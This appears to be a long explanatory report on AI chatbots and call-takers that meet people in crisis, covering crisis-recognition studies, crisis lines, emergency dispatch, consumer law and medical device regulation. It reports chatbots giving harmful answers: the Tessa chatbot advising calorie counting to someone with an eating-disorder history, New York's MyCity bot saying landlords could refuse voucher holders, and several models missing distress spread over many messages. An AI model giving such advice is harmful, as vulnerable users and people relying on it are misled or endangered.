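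The explicit triage instruction made little difference. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the definitions and asked only for one sentence of advice with a timeframe, the chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies, slightly more than before. Both versions of the test gave the chatbots a complete account. The typical message was 564 words long, left out nothing relevant and ended with a question about how urgently the person needed help, which the student with the essay never asks.

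### The same signs spread over 21 messages

Peart and colleagues tested what happens when nobody supplies the complete account. With three mental health support workers from a London service, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five warning signs. In each scenario, the user asked for help with everyday tasks over 21 messages. One version put all five signs in the last message, and the other put one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers judged how strongly an assistant should respond, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and only one of them, in one scenario, expected a weaker response when the signs were spread out.

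The table shows how often each model's last reply met that standard.

| Model | Signs together | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Despite its 3% result, GPT-5.5 suggested some form of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but less firmly than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 failed more completely and did not acknowledge distress in 57% of them. Only the last reply counted, so a model that had urged the user to see a GP five messages earlier got no credit for it. The user's messages were also fixed, so a model that asked "are you all right?" received another request about dinner instead of an answer.

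None of the scenarios included a stated plan for suicide, so these figures are not miss rates for suicidal users. In an earlier experiment on suicide that Peart and colleagues describe, three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when they received all the user's statements in one prompt, and in 50.0% when the same statements arrived over five turns. The single prompt also told the assistants to consider everything the user had said, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

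A model can recognise a crisis and still give an inadequate reply. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of the 718 conversations in DistressBench, along with lists of what a good reply should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help at some point, so the usual fault was vague or partial guidance. But 18% offered no route in the final reply, sometimes because the model had mentioned one earlier and then dropped it. Scores barely rose as the user moved from thinking about self-harm to acting on it, when a human counsellor would change course sharply.

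Models scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single messages. Rein and colleagues don't attribute the gap to conversation length, because the longer cases may have been harder. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior (2026)* followed conversations turn by turn and found that concerning replies built up over time, faster with simulated users who had mania or psychosis than with those who had depression.

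Peart and colleagues tested models without the instructions and filters that product makers add. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes one such addition, a separate safety layer that significantly reduced missed and inadequate escalations in multi-turn conversations. Product makers therefore carry part of the burden, because they can add such a layer without waiting for a better model.

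### People who would not ring a helpline

The best argument for a chatbot in a crisis is that many people won't talk to anyone else. Fewer than one in five Americans in crisis use 988 (Wise, 2026, *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*). Some people also find it easier to confide in a machine. In a screening interview with a virtual character, participants who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than those who thought a person was controlling it.

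Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. The most common reason was ease of access, followed by long waits for care and discomfort about talking to friends or family. Among users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, but 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. These figures are self-reported, and the survey can't show what would have happened to these people otherwise. Still, the 20% is too large to dismiss, and a developer that made its chatbot refuse every conversation about suicide would take away something those users say helped them.

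Access at night is a weaker argument for chatbots where a staffed crisis line is open at all hours, as 988 is. The line also appears to help. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, cites research that found about 11% fewer suicides than expected among people aged 15 to 34 after the line opened. Chatbots could save lives by reaching people who would never have rung, but they could also lead to deaths by keeping others from ringing. The surveys don't separate these two groups.

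### Where crisis lines put AI

KFF reports that the 988 crisis line often receives close to 700,000 calls, texts and chats a month, more than double the number before its launch. It also reports that about three in four 988 centres were short of staff in a 2025 survey. Despite this need for help, published accounts mostly show crisis lines using AI for other tasks and leaving the conversation to a human counsellor.

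Crisis lines can use AI to decide who gets an answer first, as Crisis Text Line was already doing in 2017. On a night of record demand that December, its algorithm moved a message from someone who had taken an overdose to the top of the queue, and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. An error here is less dangerous than in a system that sends people away, because a texter ranked too low can still reach a human, though she waits longer and may give up on a busy night.

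Crisis lines also use AI for training. The Trevor Project, which supports LGBTQ+ young people, built chatbots that play a young person in crisis so that volunteers can practise. The Next Web (2021) reported that the charity insisted everyone who contacted it would still speak to a real person. According to Crisis Now, the AI personas that the company ReflexAI offers for training counsellors grew out of that work. A poor simulation can teach volunteers bad habits, but a supervisor has a chance to correct them before the volunteers speak to callers.

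Some charities are also trying to influence the chatbots that people use instead of their services. In August, Crisis Text Line (2026) announced that it would help the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, develop standards for how AI products handle self-harm and suicide.

Letting AI answer first is still mostly a proposal. *When AI Listens First* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a helpline where a language model screens people and offers emotional support before a human does. Managers can use this kind of mathematical model to help plan staffing, but not to find out whether a suicidal person would stay in the conversation.

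### Tessa

An American charity, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), came close to making that change in 2023. In March it told its helpline staff, who had recently voted to unionise, that the line would close. It planned to direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. University researchers had designed Tessa to deliver a short course on body image using prewritten answers, not to replace a helpline. They had tested the course in a trial.

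At the end of May, days before the helpline was due to close, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder published advice she had received from the chatbot, Tessa. The advice was to count calories and aim to lose weight every week, which is dangerous for someone with her history. NEDA withdrew Tessa and still closed the helpline as planned.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI to its system after the trial. NEDA said it had not been told about the change and would not have approved it, while Cass maintained that its contract covered the upgrade. The trial results therefore applied to an earlier version of the chatbot, and NEDA, whose name was on it, had not retested the new one. A deployer can guard against this with a contract that forbids changes to the model or its answers without notice and new tests. It can also keep the old service running until the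 new one has been shown to work.

### Showing a number and transferring a person

Most chatbots refer a suicidal user to help by showing a crisis line's number. This costs the maker almost nothing and leaves the user in control, but she must make the call, wait for an answer and explain everything again. It also works only if the number appears when it should, and ChatGPT Health's crisis banner often didn't. In a transfer, by contrast, the service finds a person, passes on what the user has said and stays with her until that person replies.

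GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how 988 handles calls, texts and chats. If no local centre answers a call within two minutes, or a text or chat within five, the system sends it to a national backup centre, where counsellors know less about local services. The backup centres work only in English, so someone who asks for help in Spanish stays in the queue however long it takes. The network also routes texts by the phone's area code, so a student who has kept her number from home may reach a counsellor in the wrong state. Officials plan to correct this by April 2027.

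OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option between giving a user a crisis line's number and transferring them to the line. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative, who has to accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways the user could start that conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, but includes no transcript.

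Human review should prevent many false alarms, and the user has agreed to the arrangement in advance. But an hour is much longer than the two minutes that 988 allows for a call, and the friend may be asleep at two in the morning. The student is then left with ChatGPT's advice to contact a crisis line. She also must have set up the feature while she was well enough to do so. After NPR looked for the feature in September, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that setting it up could be difficult for someone in crisis.

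Automatically transferring every user who may be suicidal to a counsellor would overwhelm crisis lines. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For every 100 million users, that is 150,000 people a week, which is about the number of contacts the 988 crisis line receives. A developer that relied on automatic transfers would need to help pay for the counsellors.

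A smaller service, such as a clinic or a university, could transfer the users at highest risk directly to a counsellor. It would need to decide in advance what triggers a transfer, how long a user may wait and who takes over when the first counsellor is busy. The counsellor should get a short summary that the user has seen and agreed to. Counsellors may not read a full transcript, as doctors in the Boston study sometimes did not, and some users would not want a stranger to have it.

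### What state laws require

No federal statute in the United States sets a crisis protocol for chatbots, but several states passed laws in 2025. The main duties, as enacted, are these:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A published protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services | People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
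| New York, companion law | Operators of AI companions | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and referral to crisis services | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Illinois, therapy law | Anyone who provides or offers therapy in the state, including licensed therapists who use AI | No therapy or independent therapeutic decisions by AI, though licensed professionals may use it for administration and support | The state's professional regulator can fine up to $10,000 per violation |

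That same year, Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care, and Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

California and New York accept that people will confide in chatbots and regulate how the chatbots respond, whereas Illinois tries to keep AI out of the therapist's role. The Illinois approach is clearer for a product that advertises therapy but does less about a general chatbot that isn't presented as therapy. The California and New York companion laws cover systems that can sustain something like a relationship with a user, so a chatbot that a helpline used only to screen new callers might fall outside both, even though all its users could be in crisis.

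Peart and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not distress that emerges indirectly. Neither the person with panic disorder whom seven chatbots missed nor the student with the essay expressed a suicidal plan. An operator could fully comply with these laws without ever checking how the student is.

From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Those reports will show how often operators displayed a crisis line's number, but the state would also need figures from the crisis lines to learn whether anyone answered.

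## Help desks and emergency dispatch

A person in danger may also contact a service unrelated to health, such as an electricity company, a benefits office or the police non-emergency line. The maker of the AI that answers usually doesn't intend it for a medical purpose, so it isn't a medical device and nobody has to show a device regulator that it recognises emergencies.

The failure particular to these services is mistaking a dangerous case for an ordinary one. The maker of a triage app knows that some users will be seriously ill, whereas the designer of a help desk usually starts from a list of routine requests. Software can correctly match a caller to that list and still miss the danger. The number people dial doesn't show how urgent their problem is either. Crime Check, the non-emergency line in Spokane County, Washington, gets over 250,000 calls a year, and 92.9 ZZU, a local radio station,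 reports that about half of them need an immediate police response.

### A power cut and an oxygen machine

Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes how Arlington County, Virginia, handles its non-emergency line. (PSAPs, or public safety answering points, are the centres that answer 911 calls.) Amazon software asks callers why they are ringing and compares the answer with stored phrases. If it finds a match, it offers to text a link instead of passing the call to a person. The county first used this during a severe storm, for calls about fallen trees, power cuts and broken traffic lights.

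Suppose a woman in a county with the same arrangement calls during a storm. Her father depends on an oxygen concentrator that runs on household electricity, and his spare cylinder will last two hours. A recording tells her to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency, but he is breathing normally, so she stays on the line. She says, "The power's out and my dad's on oxygen." The software matches "the power's out" to storm damage and asks whether she is calling about the storm. She says yes. It offers her a link to the county's reporting page, which she accepts because she assumes somebody will read what she enters, and then it ends the call.

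The escalation failed because the software did not process the second half of her sentence, although every step worked as designed. Arlington lets callers opt out at several points and wait for a call-taker, but this woman had no reason to think her call had been misrouted. A call-taker would probably have asked how much oxygen was left. Instead, she filled in a form about the power cut, which the centre's statistics counted as a successful call, and dialled 911 when the cylinder was empty.

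Asking everyone who calls about a power cut whether anyone depends on powered medical equipment would catch this case, but not that of a tenant who reports a faulty boiler and mentions that the whole family has headaches, which may mean carbon monoxide. A broader rule would send any caller who mentions someone's health or safety to a person, even if the call also matches another rule. This would cause more false alarms, because many people who mention a sick relative need only the link.

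Kane reports 74,601 uses of the automated workflows in under nine months, or about 104,000 a year, but does not report how many callers should have reached a person. If one in 10,000 uses involved a caller like this woman, there would be about ten such cases a year.

### AI call-takers in 2026

American dispatch centres usually leave 911 calls to people and use AI on the non-emergency line. Aurelian, a Seattle company that supplies an AI call-taker named Ava, says it works with more than 50 agencies, according to WCPO's *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold*. The centre in Snohomish County, Washington, says it has put more than 200,000 non-emergency calls through Ava since late 2024, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*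 (2026) reports that Lake County, Indiana, passed 35,000 such calls within months. The centre for the Salt Lake Valley planned to start using an AI agent on 4 December, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

Centres differ in when the AI hands a call to a person. In a sample call that KIRO 7 published from Kitsap County, Washington, a caller thinks he is following a drunk driver. Ava flags a potential emergency and tells him to stay on the line for a dispatcher or hang up and dial 911. In San Diego County, callers join the dispatchers' queue if they ask for a person or if the AI can't work out how to handle their call. Minutes from Onondaga County, New York (2025), mention returning irate callers to a human. The woman with the oxygen machine is calm and doesn't ask for anyone, so only a rule based on what she says would help her.

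The argument for these systems is that they free dispatchers for people who need them. Figueroa (2026) reports in *Calif. sheriff’s department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* that non-emergency callers in San Diego who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds on one day in March, soon after the launch, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. Comparing two days proves little, but a shorter queue improves safety because some of the people in it have emergencies.

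New Orleans goes further and uses AI to answer some 911 calls. According to Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, the AI answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer but "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. The AI tells callers who say yes that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more to report, and that otherwise they may hang up.

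This is a much safer design than an open question, because the AI has to establish only one thing and involves a person if there is any doubt. It can still miss an emergency if a caller says yes and hangs up without mentioning that one of the cars has now caught fire. OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the system as a hazard but records no actual harm.

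In Seattle, human dispatchers answer 911 medical calls while AI from the Danish company Corti listens. Since December 2023, it has prompted them to consider moving some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Dispatchers make the decision and face no penalty for ignoring the prompt. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, found that referrals to the nurse line had risen by 32%, not the 50% in a Corti press release. The fire department's medical director had hoped dispatchers would also become more consistent with one another, but they did not.

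No one can tell whether the extra referrals were right, because the department has no figures on patient outcomes and the city doesn't track how long nurse-line callers wait for an ambulance. In 2022, before the live prompts began, Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours after a dispatcher sent her to the nurse line, and was later found dead at home. AI played no part in that referral, but her case shows the harm a wrong one could do. A city technology officer had warned the department in 2019 that AI on medical calls posed equity risks and recommended telling the public about it, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, but callers still didn't know in 2026.

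### Diverted calls are not a measure of safety

Most published figures on AI call-takers measure how much work they save, and the highest come from vendors. San Diego's sheriff reported that almost 20% of non-emergency calls bypassed the 911 dispatchers in the first week. Motorola Solutions, which markets the system, puts the "deflection rate" there at 71%, though it may be counting different calls or a later period. In Monterey County, California, the AI resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls (30%) without a human call-taker in April 2024, according to the centre's director in a fact sheet from the NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency.

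In *Refocusing on priorities by automating non-emergency calls*, Aurelian claims a diversion rate of about 75% at one centre. *Aurelian Call Assistant*, a page on Benton County Emergency Services' government website, gives a similar figure of 74% and attributes it to "similar agencies". An article on Police1, a police news site, also gives 74% and attributes it to agencies it doesn't name. Buyers should treat the 74% figure as advertising until someone identifies the agencies. Even an accurate diversion rate can't show that a system is safe, because every emergency the AI wrongly closes raises the rate.

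Published accounts of these centres describe no emergency that an AI call-taker missed, but this is weak reassurance because they also give no error rates. Anoka County, Minnesota, planned to assess how reliably its AI escalates calls during a trial that began in May, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Anoka County Launches AI Pilot to Screen Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Spokane tried its system for two hours. At the line's average rate, it would have received about 57 calls in that time, with perhaps 28 needing police at once, which is far too few to rule out rare misses.

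A better test would take about nine days. If staff kept answering Spokane's calls while the AI ran silently, the line would supply 3,000 urgent cases in that time, enough to test for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Because dispatch centres run both the AI-answered line and 911, they can also check more easily than GP practices how many people whose calls the AI closed rang 911 within the next day, and listen to both recordings. No national standard requires them to do this. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) names the lack of national standards as an obstacle, while urging centres to adopt AI swiftly.

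### Air Canada and New York City

Chatbots on help desks can also do harm by giving wrong information. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights at full price and applied within a week, but the airline would not pay.

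In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt, the customer, won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

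The decision is not a court judgment, as Business Law Today points out, but its reasoning puts the burden on the chatbot's deployer, regardless of who built it. That reasoning is less useful when a system fails to escalate a case. Moffatt won because he had relied on a false statement, which he could prove with a screenshot, whereas the software in the power-cut example said nothing false. The woman's family would need a broader claim in negligence or product liability.

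Kevin Kim, a New York City commissioner, referred to the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). His department had worked on the MyCity chatbot, which the city launched in autumn 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. When reporters tested it in 2024, it wrongly indicated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash.

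The city kept the chatbot running but improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions it would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal advice. Such a warning makes users responsible for checking the answers, though they asked because they didn't know the rule. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records that the city had taken it down by 4 February. A budget gap led to the shutdown, almost two years after the reporters' tests.

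Other cities are still moving this work to AI. New Orleans put AI on its 311 city-services line in April, according to *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026). Half the calls to that line are requests for information, the task MyCity's chatbot got wrong.

### Duties without device law

Consumer law mainly covers what companies tell their customers. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and since April 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Either agency could pursue a company that advertised a help line as safer than it was. Neither is well suited to regulating a county's dispatch centre, because the centre isn't selling anything.

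Sector rules come closer to addressing the oxygen case. British energy companies must keep a register of customers who may need extra help, including those who rely on medical equipment, and many American states restrict disconnecting such customers for unpaid bills. These rules identify the people at risk, but a chatbot protects them only if its maker connects it to the register. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before an agency stops their payments, but that right doesn't help someone who never applies because a chatbot wrongly said they were ineligible.

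Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, state and local governments must communicate as effectively with disabled people as with everyone else. An AI line that can't understand slurred speech could breach that duty, and would also fail a caller who is having a stroke. Tyler raises a similar concern about strong accents and dialects.

Rights to reach a human are patchy:

| Place | Who can reach a human | Status |
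|---|---|---|
| European Union | People subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | In force since 2018 |
| European Union | Consumers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool when buying financial services online | Applies since June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | People subject to significant automated decisions, under rules that now permit more of them | Revised by a 2025 act |
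| Spain | Customers of large companies and of essential services such as electricity | Law of December 2025, with a year to adapt |
| United States | Airline passengers, who must have access to live agents at all hours | Law of 2024; no general federal right |

The general European right may not cover the woman with the oxygen machine, because it is doubtful that texting someone a link counts as a decision about them. Spain's law fits her case better because it doesn't require a decision. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI that sorts emergency calls.

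In the United States, the strongest resistance to AI call-takers so far has come from unions. Hamilton County, Ohio, paused its plans after its dispatchers' union objected that the county had not bargained over them. In October, a union sued over Onondaga County's system, arguing that New York law forbids moving government employees' work to AI, according to Police1's *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls* (2026). As reported, neither dispute centres on whether the software recognises emergencies.

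### What a guaranteed human costs

Dispatchers are scarce. In San Diego, 17 of 115 dispatcher posts were vacant, and a centre on Washington's Olympic Peninsula at one point had only nine of its 20 posts filled, according to Daily Dispatch. San Diego's AI costs $150,000 a year to run. If every caller could insist on a dispatcher, dispatchers would lose some of the time the AI frees for 911 calls.

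Suppose a line receives 200,000 calls a year, a fifth of callers ask for a human, and each of those calls takes three minutes. Answering them would take 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one full-time post. If one call in 10,000 hides an emergency, there are 20 a year, so even if the human route caught them all, it would use about 100 staff hours for each one caught. That is a modest amount of time to prevent a death, though not every hidden emergency would end in one.

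Keeping a person available overnight costs less where staff already work all night, as they do in a dispatch centre. A small company or charity would need about five employees to keep one seat filled around the clock, so it would do better to share a night line with other organisations.

A right to ask for a human also protects only people who know they need one. The woman with the oxygen machine didn't ask, so the software has to transfer some callers who don't ask. A transfer into a queue with no time limit guarantees little, particularly in a storm, when many people ring at once. The deployer should set a maximum wait and put callers who mention someone's health or safety ahead of those who prefer to talk to a person.

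## Medical device rules and evidence standards before launch

Suppose a man with a tight chest types the same words into his GP practice's triage tool and into ChatGPT, and both tell him to see a doctor tomorrow. Device law applies to the triage tool because its maker sells it for triage. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a medical product, and when it launched ChatGPT Health it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A regulator may therefore require evidence about the triage tool before patients use it, but none about ChatGPT.

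### From a claim to a risk class

Regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK follow roughly the same steps, beginning with a product's intended purpose. In the EU, the manufacturer states this in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. American law calls it the intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it. A purpose is medical if it involves diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Telling patients whether their chest pain needs an ambulance therefore counts as medical, while helping them book an appointment does not.

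Regulators then look at what each part of the software does. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches for data, so an online form that passes a patient's words to a receptionist is not a device. Software that ranks those requests by urgency probably is a device. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several functions from the definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), these include administrative support for a health facility, electronic patient records and encouragement of a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease. This function-by-function approach is why GP Triage Ltd can treat its assessment module as a device and its booking layer as ordinary software.

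The last step is assigning the risk class, which largely determines who checks the evidence. American devices fall into classes I, II and III. Most AI devices so far have been in class II, and their makers usually had to show only that the product was "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, through a procedure called a 510(k). Makers of new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use the de novo route, while class III devices need clinical evidence and full approval. The EU and Britain use classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For class IIa and above, an independent, government-designated organisation must examine the maker's evidence. For most class I software, the maker itself declares compliance.

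### Why advice to patients falls outside the American exemption

The Cures Act also exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
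4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A triage tool that advises patients fails the third criterion, however good its advice is, and the fourth, because there is no professional to review its reasoning. The Oxford project, in which a clinician reads an AI summary before triaging the patient, has a better claim to the exemption, provided the clinician can see what the summary and the complexity score are based on.

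In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on this exemption, saying it would not enforce device rules on otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent approach as "somewhat deregulatory", but this change helps makers of tools for professionals, and software that gives patients recommendations about their own illness is still not exempt.

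Not every American symptom checker needs the FDA's permission. Under a separate policy on medical apps, the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules on some software it considers low risk. Its examples include symptom questionnaires that recommend a suitable type of health facility, which is much of what a simple triage tool does. The FDA wrote the policy with questionnaires and checklists in mind, and has not made clear how far it applies to a language model that composes its own questions.

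The FDA also updated its guidance on general wellness products in January. Under this guidance, the agency does not apply its medical device requirements to low-risk products that promise only benefits such as relaxation or better sleep and don't claim to treat a disease. A company can therefore sell a chatbot for "managing stress" without FDA review, but it would need authorisation to sell the same conversations as a treatment for depression. Users won't necessarily know which kind of product they are using.

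### Rule 11 and Britain's older classes

In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

A literal reading of the rule could put almost any triage tool in class III, because wrongly telling a patient to wait can be fatal. EU guidance is less strict because it considers both how serious the patient's condition is and what the information is used for. It borrows an international scheme in which triage "drives" a patient's care, which ranks below diagnosing or treating. This suggests class IIb for critical conditions and IIa for less serious ones.

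A maker has a reason to state that its tool is not for emergencies, because this supports a lower risk class. But the statement won't stop someone who mistakes an emergency for a cold from using the tool. Regulators should expect such patients and require tests that include them, whatever the instructions say. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to loosen Rule 11 makes those tests more important.

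Britain still uses rules based on a 1993 EU directive, which has no equivalent of Rule 11. Software goes into class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis, but much other medical software is in class I. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more software into higher classes. Until it does, a maker can often launch a triage tool in Britain by declaring that the tool meets the rules, although the same tool would need an outside examination in the EU.

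The table applies these rules to three products.

| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP triage tool that advises patients | A device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules on a simple questionnaire | Class IIa or IIb, with an outside examination | A device, often in class I on the maker's own declaration |
| AI therapist sold to treat depression | A device that needs FDA authorisation, probably in class II | Class IIa or higher, with an outside examination | A device, often in class I unless it also diagnoses |
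| General chatbot that answers health questions | Not a device while its maker gives it no medical purpose | The same | The same |

A therapist chatbot could fall into a higher risk class in the EU than in Britain. The EU guidance gives the example of software that assesses a patient's depression and adapts the treatment to the result, and places it in class III, the same class as a pacemaker. In Britain, a therapist chatbot that only treats may remain in class I. A company selling the same chatbot in both markets could therefore face the strictest examination before launch in the EU and none in Britain.

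The MHRA wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one adapted for a medical purpose probably is. A company that builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model is responsible for complying with device law, even though the model's developer did most of the training.

### Emergency calls under the AI Act

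The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and one high-risk category closely matches first-contact systems. It covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A system can fall into this category without being a medical device, so the Act covers some dispatch software that device law does not.

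European rules would probably cover software like Corti's, which listens to emergency medical calls in Seattle. They might not cover an AI call-taker on a non-emergency line, because its maker could argue that the calls are not emergency calls, although about half of those to Spokane's line need police immediately. A GP triage tool may not count as *emergency* triage either, since most of its users need a routine appointment.

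Makers of high-risk AI systems must manage known risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers must assign competent staff to oversee the systems, monitor how they work and keep their logs. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need an outside examination, including medical devices in class IIa and above, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A GP triage tool in class IIa will therefore count as high-risk, but European patients won't get the extra protection for almost two more years.

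### What an AI therapist would have to prove

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about mental health devices that use generative AI. It described a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression, then versions that people could buy without a prescription, that diagnosed people without a doctor, or that treated children. For these versions, it asked the committee about benefits, risks, the evidence needed before sale, and monitoring afterwards.

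Committee members favoured clinical trials with a suitable comparison group and enough follow-up to show whether any benefit lasted. They also wanted makers to track suicidal thoughts and provide a way to reach a human in a crisis. The committee did not vote, so makers received a range of opinions rather than a standard to meet.

The comparison group would greatly affect what such a trial could show. Almost any sympathetic conversation might help more than being on a waiting list. A chatbot might do slightly worse than a human therapist yet still be valuable to people who would otherwise get no treatment. A maker could choose whichever comparison suited its product, so the FDA needs to decide which comparison supports which claim.

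Even a good trial of a chatbot that treats depression would reveal little about rare, serious harms. If none of 300 patients attempted suicide, the true rate could still be 1 in 100, by the rule of three. The maker would also need to test how the chatbot responds to users who say outright that they are suicidal and to users who show signs of it over many messages.

Some experts at the meeting were more worried about products that would never go through such a trial. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA has since added guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices to its list of documents in preparation.

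### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might assess these products. The paper has no legal force and is not draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years to arrive. Still, the 2026 discussion paper is the clearest account so far of what the FDA may want from device makers.

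The paper rates each function by how independently the software acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The lowest level of independence is information that does not direct the user, such as a heart disease risk score. Above it are advice that directs the user to do something, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes several of the discussion paper's examples of risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-busting treatment for a stroke.

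Several of the paper's points apply well to triage. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive if the advice still tells the patient what to do. A conversation can start with general information and become directive, so the FDA would consider how it develops over several turns. The paper counts sending too many people to emergency care as a harm, as well as sending too few. It also suggests that advice to patients may carry more risk than advice to clinicians, because patients are less able to spot an error. Bean and colleagues' trial supports that view, since people using chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than people using their usual sources.

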